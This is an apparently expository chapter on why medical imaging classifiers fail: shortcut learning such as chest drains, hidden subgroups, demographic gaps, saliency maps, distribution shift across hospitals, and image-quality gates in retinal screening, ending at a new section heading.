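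Software that detects collapsed lungs is meant to find untreated patients. A patient with a chest drain already has a diagnosis and is usually in little danger, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. If a detector finds 95% of treated cases and 60% of untreated ones, its sensitivity is 88% on a test set in which 80% of cases are treated. Its sensitivity is only 60% in an emergency department where patients are having their first X-ray, because none of them has a drain yet. If a hospital uses the software to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, patients who are already being treated go to the front of the queue.

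A capsule classifier could acquire a similar shortcut from the ink or metal clips that endoscopists leave beside lesions they have treated.

### Hospitals, ink and letters

Before researchers documented drains as a shortcut, they had found that a patient's hospital could serve as one. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

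Networks could easily learn this rule. One trained to identify the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined AUROC was higher because it included many pairs of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and a healthy NIH patient, which the network could rank correctly just by recognising the hospital. On images from Indiana, where recognising the hospital didn't help, the AUROC was 0.815.

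Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was in each. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on the combined test than when the rates were equal, but it did no better on the Indiana images. A developer who pools images from a specialist centre and a screening clinic risks the same error, even if no patient's images appear in both the training and test sets.

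*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists two more early cases. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues linked surgical ink on the skin to the performance of a melanoma classifier. Dermatologists presumably draw around worrying moles more often, so the ink is correlated with the diagnosis. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported that COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays used laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. If the COVID-19 images and the comparison images come from different hospitals, the style or position of a letter can reveal the source. Zech and colleagues had already found that laterality markers helped their network identify the hospital.

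### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from an encoder, a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images, often together with their written reports. They freeze its weights and train only a small final classifier on its output. If the encoder represents drains, training still favors a final classifier that uses them as a shortcut, even though a richer representation might be expected to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

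Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested this with chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. In their training set, 75% of images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not. They then measured performance on two kinds of test image. In aligned images, diseased patients have a drain and healthy patients do not, so judging by the drain gives the right answer. Misaligned images reverse this pattern.

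| Model | AUROC, aligned | AUROC, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, all weights trained | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen encoder | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen encoder | 0.90 | 0.64 |

An AUROC of 0.23 means that the DenseNet ranked a healthy patient with a drain above an untreated patient with a collapsed lung in 77% of pairs. The frozen encoders reduced the problem but did not remove it. Part of their advantage may come from freezing, which kept training from reshaping their features around the drain. The test set had only 100 images, about 25 for each combination of disease and drain, so an AUROC near 0.6 has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.15. The gaps between the columns are too large to be explained by that uncertainty.

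Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts inside MedCLIP, an encoder trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 small classifiers (probes) at successive depths of its frozen image network and trained each to detect a collapsed lung in the NIH images. Scores from the first 13 blocks stayed close to 0.5. In later blocks, scores moved furthest from 0.5 for images of a collapsed lung, with or without a chest drain. Among images without a collapsed lung, scores moved further if a drain was present. Boland and colleagues had seen similar late jumps when they added small coloured squares to images as artificial shortcuts, whereas noise spread across the whole image had its effect in earlier layers.

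This is weaker evidence than Kina and Petersen's results. Confidence was measured as the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a confident score for a healthy patient with a drain may well have been correct. The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.94 and 0.77. But the two gaps may not measure the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the healthy images by drain status, and if they compared patients with drains only with each other, the drain could not have helped the network distinguish healthy patients from sick ones.

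The drain labels were also unreliable. For images without a collapsed lung, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from an automatic drain detector, which reported drains in 46% of them. They inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the detector had labelled as having none. They describe their findings as signs of shortcut learning, and the data do not support a stronger claim.

### Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut

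The most direct remedy is to change the training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Müller and Berens (2026) compared this with several more complicated methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on CheXpert images in which 95% of patients were either men with an effusion or women without one. They then tested the networks on CheXpert's ordinary test images and on a set with the pattern reversed, in which most patients with an effusion were women.

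Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations, here women with an effusion and men without, until the four groups are equally common. Feature disentanglement changes the network instead. It splits the internal representation of an image into two parts, *z*₁ for predicting the disease and *z*₂ for predicting sex, and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the two parts carry overlapping information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

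*D* measures the statistical dependence between the parts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *D* can be distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent, or an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. Adversarial training instead penalises any representation from which a second classifier can predict the patient's sex.

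| Training method | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, pattern reversed | Accuracy of predicting sex from the disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

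Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The best disentanglement methods added about one percentage point, well within the variation between training runs, although they removed more information about sex. The added benefit was larger on retinal scans with an artificial shortcut. With the pattern reversed, rebalancing alone reached 0.90, and distance correlation with rebalancing reached 0.98.

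A 95% correlation is extreme, and in a parallel experiment with handwritten digits, the methods made no substantial difference until the correlation exceeded 85%. All the methods also require the developer to know what the shortcut is and to have a label for it on every training image. Although hospitals record a patient's sex, they rarely record whether a drain is visible in an image.

Boland and colleagues reduce the need for labels by using two networks. They train a "teacher" on a small set of images chosen to exclude the shortcut, then train a "student" on the full, biased collection while penalising it for departing from the teacher's predictions at each layer. In many of their experiments, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. Someone still has to suspect the shortcut before they can choose images without it.

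Kina and Petersen propose correcting the trained network's scores without changing the network itself. They treat a shortcut as a calibration error, a mismatch between a model's scores and how often it is right. In their training images, disease is common among patients with a drain and uncommon among the rest. The network learns this difference and reflects it in its scores, which are therefore wrong wherever the difference does not hold.

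For example, suppose that 75% of training patients with a drain have the disease and 25% of those without a drain do. An untreated patient whose lungs look twice as likely to be diseased as healthy gets a score of 0.40. A healthy patient with a drain, whose lungs look twice as likely to be healthy, gets 0.60. The correction removes the effect of each group's prevalence π by adjusting the odds:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

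Here *r* is the original score and *r′* is the corrected score. The untreated patient's score rises to 0.67 and the healthy patient's falls to 0.33, which puts them in the right order. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on held-out images, weighted so that disease was equally common in both.

The correction raised the DenseNet's AUROC on misaligned images from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must have contained useful information about the lungs that its final scores obscured. Its AUROC on aligned images fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because much of its original performance had depended on the drain. MedSigLIP's AUROC rose to 0.87 on misaligned images and fell to 0.76 on aligned ones. The correction seems to have overcorrected MedSigLIP, because the model now did better when the drain was misleading.

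The software has to know whether each new patient has a drain before it can apply the right curve, but the drain detector that Kina and Petersen used to label their images had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. The correction also raises the scores of all patients without a drain but does not change their order, so in an emergency department where nobody has a drain, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The method's AUROC figures do not show this limit.

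### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" or "fracture" covers cases that look very different from one another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues introduced the term hidden stratification for datasets that contain unlabelled subgroups on which a classifier may do badly without anyone noticing. A shortcut, which is a feature that the classifier uses, can cause it to fail on such a subgroup. For example, a network that relied on the drain did worse on untreated patients, who were not labelled as a separate group. A classifier can also fail on a subgroup simply because the disease is faint or rare there.

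A classifier can perform worse on some subgroups even when there is no known shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture classifier with an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was only 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone.

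The subtle fractures made up 6% of all fractures but about 4 of the 12 that the network missed. If it had missed all 38 subtle fractures, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%. An average weights each subgroup by its size, so a network can fail completely on a small subgroup without lowering the average much. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that performance in a subgroup can differ from the average by more than 20%. Failures in a small subgroup can do disproportionate harm, because dangerous forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones.

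Poor labels can also create a subgroup on which a classifier performs badly. In a public collection of bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the images that showed degenerative joint disease were originally labeled "abnormal", perhaps because radiologists often leave such a common finding out of their reports. A network trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images with metal implants, which are hard to overlook.

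Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding hidden subgroups. The first is to decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test set, as the radiologist did for hip fractures. This gives the clearest figures, but only for subgroups somebody has thought of. The number of subgroups also grows quickly, since four yes-or-no attributes define 16. If a developer tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to differ by chance.

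In an error audit, a clinician looks through the classifier's misses and false alarms for something they have in common, which is how the drain problem was found. Rare subgroups are easy to overlook this way. Suppose a test set has 1,000 abnormal images, of which 10 show an unusual tumour, and the classifier misses 5 of those 10 and 5% of the rest. The auditor has to notice that 5 of the roughly 55 missed images show the same kind of tumour.

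Clustering automates part of the search for hidden subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the features the network computes just before its final scores, grouped images with similar features, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so a clinician comparing the groups would probably have noticed the difference. For the bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate out images showing implants or degenerative disease.

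*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to discard variation that does not help it predict the label. Clustering the network's features can find a drain, which the network uses, but may well miss a slight change in image noise that lowers accuracy and leaves little trace in the features. Hospital records may not help either, since, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the subgroups that matter clinically do not always match the information developers have.

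### Sex, age and ethnicity

Developers can check for performance gaps between demographic groups more easily than between most other subgroups, because hospitals usually record at least sex and age. Whether a gap appears depends heavily on the training data. Achara and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images to detect pleural effusion. All but 25 of the patients with an effusion were women, and all but 25 of those without one were men. When they tested the networks on equal numbers from each group, one network's accuracy was only 26% in its worst group. Real datasets are rarely so unbalanced. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference in AUROC between women and men for detecting collapsed lungs in the NIH images.

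A network may represent a patient's sex without using it to diagnose disease. Achara and colleagues could predict sex from the internal features of their biased network with an AUROC of 0.92. They could do so almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.91, for a network trained on balanced data, which performed much better on its worst group. Demographic information inside a model is therefore poor evidence of bias, and developers have to compare error rates between groups.

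Subgroups with equal AUROCs can still differ in sensitivity. If every woman's score is 0.2 lower than that of a man with the same findings, the AUROC within each sex is identical, but a single threshold of 0.5 misses a larger share of diseased women than of diseased men. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals. Those intervals will often be wide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% in one group to 90% in another, a test needs about 430 abnormal cases in each group. ProScan's lesion test had 129 abnormal patients in total.

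A classifier's performance can also differ between groups for reasons other than the group itself. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of obvious fractures and 60% of subtle ones at every age. If 40% of fractures are subtle in children and 10% in older adults, its sensitivity is 81% in children and 91.5% in older adults, even though it does not use age. This explanation does not reduce the risk to children, but it means that the remedy is to improve detection of subtle fractures. Adding more images of children with obvious fractures would not help much.

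*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* separated the causes of errors in classifiers that judge small regions of a mammogram. Architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible lump, made misses more likely even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with misses, and denser tissue affected false alarms but not misses. The non-significant result for race does not show that miss rates were equal across races, and it applies only to these classifiers. Still, an analysis limited to demographic groups would have overlooked the strongest reported cause of missed abnormalities.

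### What saliency maps can and cannot reveal

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each area contributed to the classifier's score. Developers often present these maps as evidence that a classifier bases its score on the disease. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes the map from the last layer of filters, which retains only coarse information about position. In the network that Zech and colleagues used, that layer divided a chest X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid.

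A map of the image regions that influenced a classifier does not identify the features it used there. A chest drain often lies next to the collapsed lung, so a bright patch over that part of the chest could mean that the network recognises either the lung or the tube. Some shortcuts have no particular location. When Zech and colleagues mapped the evidence for a hospital's identity, many of the squares in the image contributed. A clinician would also have trouble recognising a shortcut such as the patient's sex, because its traces may be spread over the whole image or invisible to people.

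A map that highlights the wrong place is also ambiguous. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine them into one summary. On breast ultrasound images, a transformer could give the correct diagnosis while the patches most similar to its summary lay outside the tumour. A convolutional network tended to highlight the tumour. Bai and colleagues interpret the transformer's result as reliance on the background. But a transformer passes information between patches, so a background patch may hold information that came from the tumour.

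Individual maps also vary between training runs, and a developer can easily choose convincing examples. Achara and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a statistical test on a whole set of images. They compared the suspect network with one trained to predict the patient's sex and one trained to detect the disease on balanced data. For each network, they divided every image into regions, ranked the regions by their contribution, and took each region's median rank across all images. They then tested whether the suspect network and the sex predictor agreed on which regions mattered, after accounting for the balanced network's rankings.

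For the heavily biased pleural effusion networks, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added more men with an effusion and more women without one. They also tried to repair the networks by using the maps to reduce the weight of suspect regions. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for another. On photographs of faces, where the shortcut was concentrated in certain areas, the same repair raised this accuracy from 21% to 75% for one network.

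The test requires a specific suspected feature, labels for that feature, and images in which the same region shows roughly the same part of the body. Chest X-rays meet the last condition, but capsule images do not, because the capsule turns as it travels and a lesion can appear anywhere in the frame.

In the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) warns against relying too heavily on explanation methods to make medical AI safe. When a gate discards an image, an explanation map also helps only if someone retrieves that image. Comparing error rates with and without the suspected feature, as the radiologist's drain labels made possible, directly tests the feature's effect on patients without a map.

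## Changes in scanners, sites, patients and image quality

A classifier that recognises a collapsed lung without relying on the chest drain can still fail when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts screening a different group of patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the images developers used to build a model and the images it classifies in use. Shortcuts make the loss of accuracy worse, because a feature that predicted the disease at one hospital may not predict it at the next, but a network that uses no shortcuts can also lose accuracy at a new site.

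### Four kinds of shift

The chance of meeting a particular image *x* with a particular label *y* is a product of two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(y) \times P(x \mid y)$$

*P*(*y*) is how common the label is, and *P*(*x* | *y*) describes what images with that label look like. A shift can change either factor, or the rule doctors use to assign labels.

In an acquisition shift, the patients stay the same but the images look different. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) describes an extreme case in India. Developers had built the algorithm from hospital photographs, which experts took through dilated pupils with table-top cameras. Field workers then used it in people's homes, on photographs taken through undilated pupils with a handheld camera.

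A population shift is a change in the people being screened. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled photographs from 45 sites that used ARDA, Google's retinal screening software. The software could not grade 32.5% of the photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. A programme that began to screen mostly people over 60 would therefore have many more images rejected, even with the same cameras and software.

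A prevalence shift changes only how common the disease is, as when a hospital moves a test from a specialist clinic to general screening.

In a concept shift, doctors change what counts as the disease. Brant and colleagues diagnosed diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, from fatty deposits visible near that centre. A hospital with optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section, can look for the swelling itself. A patient with swelling but no deposits has the disease only by the second definition, so the classifier's error rate can change even if every image and score stays the same.

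A new site often brings several of these shifts at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even within one Spanish hospital, Pedersen and colleagues found an AUROC for detecting enlarged hearts of 0.917 on one make of X-ray machine and 0.893 on another. The machines may explain this small gap, but the patients imaged on each may also have differed.

### The same test in a healthier population

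Prevalence shift is the easiest kind to analyse, because sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Suppose both are 95% and a clinic tests 10,000 people.

| | 5% of people are ill | 1% of people are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Healthy and flagged | 475 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 16% |
| Ill and passed as normal | 25 | 5 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.7% | 99.9% |

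The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is healthy in both columns, but the number of correct flags falls by four fifths. For a prevalence π, the general formula is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

Brant and colleagues measured ARDA's sensitivity for severe retinopathy at 97.0% and its specificity at 96.4%. Only 3.7% of the gradable photographs showed severe disease, and the positive predictive value was 50.7%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be about 75% in a clinic where 10% of patients have severe disease and about 21% where 1% do.

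A hospital that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation without a new study. The other three kinds of shift change the sensitivity or specificity itself, and the hospital cannot calculate by how much. Prevalence also rarely changes alone, since a clinic with more disease often has more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

### Tests at other hospitals

External validation tests a classifier on images from an institution that supplied no training data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained two common networks on 191,027 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset and tested them on about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. For collapsed lungs and fluid around the lung, AUROCs fell from between 0.91 and 0.94 to between 0.81 and 0.86. The largest drop was for a DenseNet detecting collapsed lungs. It ranked a healthy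 patient above one with a collapsed lung in 6.5% of pairs at Stanford and 19% in Boston.

The true drops may be somewhat smaller. The Stanford test had only 202 images, and Zhang and colleagues also used them to choose the best version of each network, which inflates the Stanford results. They report that the network that was better at detecting collapsed lungs at Stanford was the worse one in Boston, but the confidence intervals overlap widely at both sites.

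Zhang and colleagues suggest a population shift as one cause. In 15 of the 18 collapsed lungs that the DenseNet detected with high confidence, its saliency map concentrated on the upper right lung. Doctors can puncture a lung while placing a catheter in a large vein, often on the right, and they suspect that such cases were overrepresented at Stanford. This remains a hypothesis because it rests on a small number of maps.

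*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found more broadly that no network architecture was consistently robust across four public collections of chest X-rays. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven architectures on each collection in turn and tested each trained network on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, mapped the labels to six shared categories, and kept all of a patient's images in the same split of the data. The table gives the median AUROC of the seven networks.

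| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | **0.82** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.51 | **0.87** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 0.52 | 0.64 | **0.91** | 0.87 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The figures in bold are for networks tested on the collection that trained them. Many of the others are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A DenseNet had the best internal AUROC on three of the four collections, but when trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest it scored 0.49, while a ResNet scored 0.86. On ChestX-ray14, the same ResNet scored 0.50 and a third architecture scored highest, at 0.74. Choosing the right architecture therefore cannot protect a product against a change of hospital.

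The sizes of these drops may not be typical. Rafferty and Rajan's networks scored between 0.56 and 0.70 when moved from Stanford's images to Boston's, far below Zhang and colleagues' results for the same two collections. Zhang and colleagues studied two diseases rather than six categories and had roughly 17 times as many training images. Rafferty and Rajan also trained each network only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between architectures. Their PadChest subset had only 48 collapsed lungs, and the roughly five that would have been in the test set determined a sixth of the average score.

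Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. Rafferty and Rajan chose each network's thresholds on images from its own collection and kept them fixed elsewhere, as a hospital with a locked product would have to. A ResNet trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 76% on images from that collection. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%. It flagged practically every image for every disease, so reporting the sensitivity alone would be misleading. Its AUROC there was 0.66, so the scores still carried some information that the fixed thresholds did not use.

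Retinal classifiers have given mixed results. In the house-to-house study, the algorithm correctly labelled only 62.7% of the eyes that needed referral for retinopathy. It may have rejected some of the others as unreadable, which could still have led to a referral. But *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that Google's algorithm performed well in Thailand. Its sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy ranged from 89% to 99%, while that of the regional human graders varied more, from 41% to 91%. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) also found a deep learning algorithm more accurate than human graders on all eight camera types it compared.

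### Why one external site is weak evidence

In Rafferty and Rajan's tests, a ResNet-101 trained on CheXpert scored 0.82 on CheXpert itself, 0.88 on PadChest, 0.63 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.61 on ChestX-ray14. Whether the network appeared to generalise therefore depended on the choice of external site, and a developer with access only to PadChest would have seen no drop in its score.

Testing more patients at the same hospital doesn't show whether a classifier will work at other hospitals. Ten thousand patients give a precise estimate for that hospital, but they are still a sample of one hospital. The formula behind the rule of three applies to sites as well as patients. If a classifier fails at a fraction *p* of hospitals, the chance of seeing no failures at *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 1, that chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 95%, so success at one hospital is compatible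 with failure at nearly all the others. If the classifier fails at one hospital in five, a developer needs to test it at 14 sites to have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure.

Few manufacturers test at 14 hospitals, and the hospitals they use are seldom a random sample. Partner hospitals may have the same equipment as the training site, or staff with a special interest in the disease. With only three or four sites, a manufacturer learns more by choosing ones that differ in camera, patients and operators, and by reporting each site separately. An average across sites can hide poor performance at one hospital, just as an average across patients can hide poor performance in a subgroup.

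### Blur, bubbles, compression and camera updates

Images also vary within a single hospital, sometimes from one second to the next. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which obscures small lesions most. Suppose a red spot on the retina measures three by three pixels and is 30 brightness levels darker than its surroundings. Blur that averages over windows of nine by nine pixels reduces the spot's contrast to about 3 levels, because the spot fills only 9 of the 81 pixels. A lesion 50 pixels wide would keep its full contrast except near its edge. A classifier can therefore lose much of its sensitivity to early disease while still recognising advanced disease.

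Motion blurs an image in one direction. In capsule endoscopy, a capsule that moves quickly through a stretch of bowel also takes fewer images of it, and those images are more likely to be blurred. A lesion there then has fewer chances to appear in a frame clear enough to identify it.

Bubbles and debris can hide a lesion or look like one. A bubble, for example, has a round outline and bright reflections. Poor bowel preparation is worse than scattered bubbles because it affects long stretches of the recording, so it can hide a lesion in every frame that would show it. In some patients the bowel is poorly cleaned because a narrowing holds up its contents, so excluding badly prepared patients from a test may also exclude cases of disease.

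Compression discards detail to save storage or, in a capsule endoscope, battery power and radio bandwidth. Common methods cut the picture into small blocks and store the finest variations within each block less precisely. This can erase faint texture and leave visible edges between blocks. Developers lose further detail when they shrink images to fit a network. Zhang and colleagues reduced each X-ray to 256 pixels along its shorter side. If that side covers 35 cm, each pixel covers about 1.4 mm, and a 6 mm nodule is about four pixels across. Rafferty and Rajan point out that most public collections already hold much smaller images than hospitals use.

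A software update to the camera can change every image at once. It may sharpen edges, remove noise or adjust colour, which can make the picture look better to a physician but also shift the classifier's scores. Suppose the raw scores of abnormal images follow a bell curve, and the manufacturer has set the threshold so that 95% of them exceed it. If an update lowers every score by one standard deviation, sensitivity falls to 74%. The AUROC would not change, because the order of the images stays the same.

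Restricting a classifier to one named camera, as IDx-DR's label does, doesn't prevent camera software updates from changing its scores unless the restriction also covers the software version. Before an update goes live, a manufacturer can photograph the same patients or test objects with both versions and compare the classifier's scores. Monitoring after release can catch unannounced changes.

Classifiers are also sensitive to tiny image changes designed to fool them. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would move the score towards the wrong label. The changes can be too small to see, but their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and in a simple model that gives each number equal weight, coordinated changes move the score nearly 400 times as far as random changes of the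 same size, most of which cancel out. Such attacks show that a network can give different diagnoses to images that look the same to a person. They do not show how often a classifier will fail in a clinic, because the dust, motion and sensor noise that affect images every day are not chosen to cause errors. An attack also requires access to the image between the camera and the classifier, which makes it a problem of computer security.

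### The two errors of a quality gate

A quality gate, a classifier that rejects poor images, can pass an unreadable image or reject a readable one. The house-to-house study in India measured both errors on 20,489 eyes. The algorithm accepted 91.2% of the readable eyes and rejected 65.1% of the unreadable ones, and 58.6% of its rejections were correct. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

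| | Readable by the reference standard | Unreadable by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts | 15,700 | 1,150 |
| Software rejects | 1,510 | 2,130 |

The software issued results for the 1,150 unreadable eyes it accepted, even though their images did not support them. If such an eye is diseased and the result is negative, the patient goes home reassured and bears all the harm, and neither the patient nor the clinic has any sign of the error.

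The opposite error, rejecting a readable eye, is easy to notice. The software did this 1,510 times, and each rejection could lead to another photograph, eye drops to dilate the pupil or a trip to a specialist. These extra steps burden patients and clinic staff, and make other patients wait longer for an appointment.

The manufacturer has a reason to make the image-quality gate strict, because the accuracy figures then exclude difficult images. Suppose 100 patients have the disease. The classifier detects 97% of the 80 whose images are clear and 60% of the 20 whose images are poor, so without a gate it finds about 90 patients. With a gate that rejects every poor image, its published sensitivity rises to 97%, but the number of patients diagnosed depends on what happens to the 20 whose images were rejected.

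| Rejected patients who attend a specialist examination | Patients diagnosed, of 100 |
|---|---|
| All | 98 |
| 60% | 90 |
| Half | 88 |
| None | 78 |

If the specialist misses no cases, the gate helps only when more than 60% of the rejected patients attend the specialist appointment, because the classifier would have found 60% of the cases among them anyway. Attendance may well exceed 60% at a city clinic with an eye department next door, but it may not at a rural clinic whose patients have to take another day off work.

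### Google's system in Thai clinics, and later field studies

Google's first field study of its retinal software showed how much trouble rejected images could cause. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses normally sent photographs away for grading and could wait up to ten weeks for a result, whereas the software was meant to return one in less than ten minutes.

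MIT Technology Review reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The original procedure sent patients with rejected images to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time trying to retake or edit rejected photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

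The researchers responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This moved some of the burden from patients to specialists, who were also scarce, but reviewing a photograph takes a specialist far less time than an appointment.

The nurses may have been wrong about the rejected images. In the 2019 Thai comparison, adjudicators reviewed a sample of photographs on which the regional graders and the algorithm disagreed about readability, and sided with the algorithm 70.9% of the time. People differ on which images are readable, so the measured error rates of a quality gate depend on whose judgement the study takes as correct.

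A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed. It screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and had retina specialists check every image as a safeguard. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was nearly the same. The programme still referred 31.5% of patients, some for disease and others for ungradable images or poor vision, so high accuracy on readable photographs did not remove the burden on specialist clinics.

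When Brant and colleagues reported on ARDA in Tamil Nadu, it had screened about 600,000 people and still rejected many photographs. In a random sample of 4,537 photographs, the software classified 20.9% as ungradable for retinopathy, while panels of three ophthalmologists classified 13.1% as ungradable. The ophthalmologists must therefore have found at least 351 (37%) of the software's 947 rejected photographs gradable. A remote review like the one in Thailand might have spared many of those patients a referral. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers made the quality check strict to protect the accuracy of the disease classifier that follows it, and that an institution could in principle choose another setting.

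Better photography might reduce rejections more than a better classifier would. In a US comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained ophthalmic photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The patients may also have differed, so training alone might not close the gap.

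In Tamil Nadu, as in the IDx-DR trial, the results depended heavily on the rule for rejected images. Ophthalmologists found severe retinopathy in 146 photographs, and the software graded four of these as only moderate. Four misses out of 146 would give a sensitivity of 97.3%, but the published figure of 97.0% fits a total of about 134, so the software probably rejected the other dozen as ungradable. All 146 patients still qualified for referral because the programme referred anyone with moderate disease or an ungradable eye. If it had treated ungradable images as showing no disease, it would have missed about 8% of the severe cases, and the published sensitivity would have been the same.

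## Confidence scores and the detection of unfamiliar images

A quality gate rejects images that are hard to read, but a classifier can also misread a sharp image if its training data contained nothing similar. Because the classifier gives a confidence score with every answer, the device can act on high-scoring answers and leave the rest to a person. This safeguard works only if scores tend to be low when the classifier is wrong.

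### Why a score is not a probability of being right

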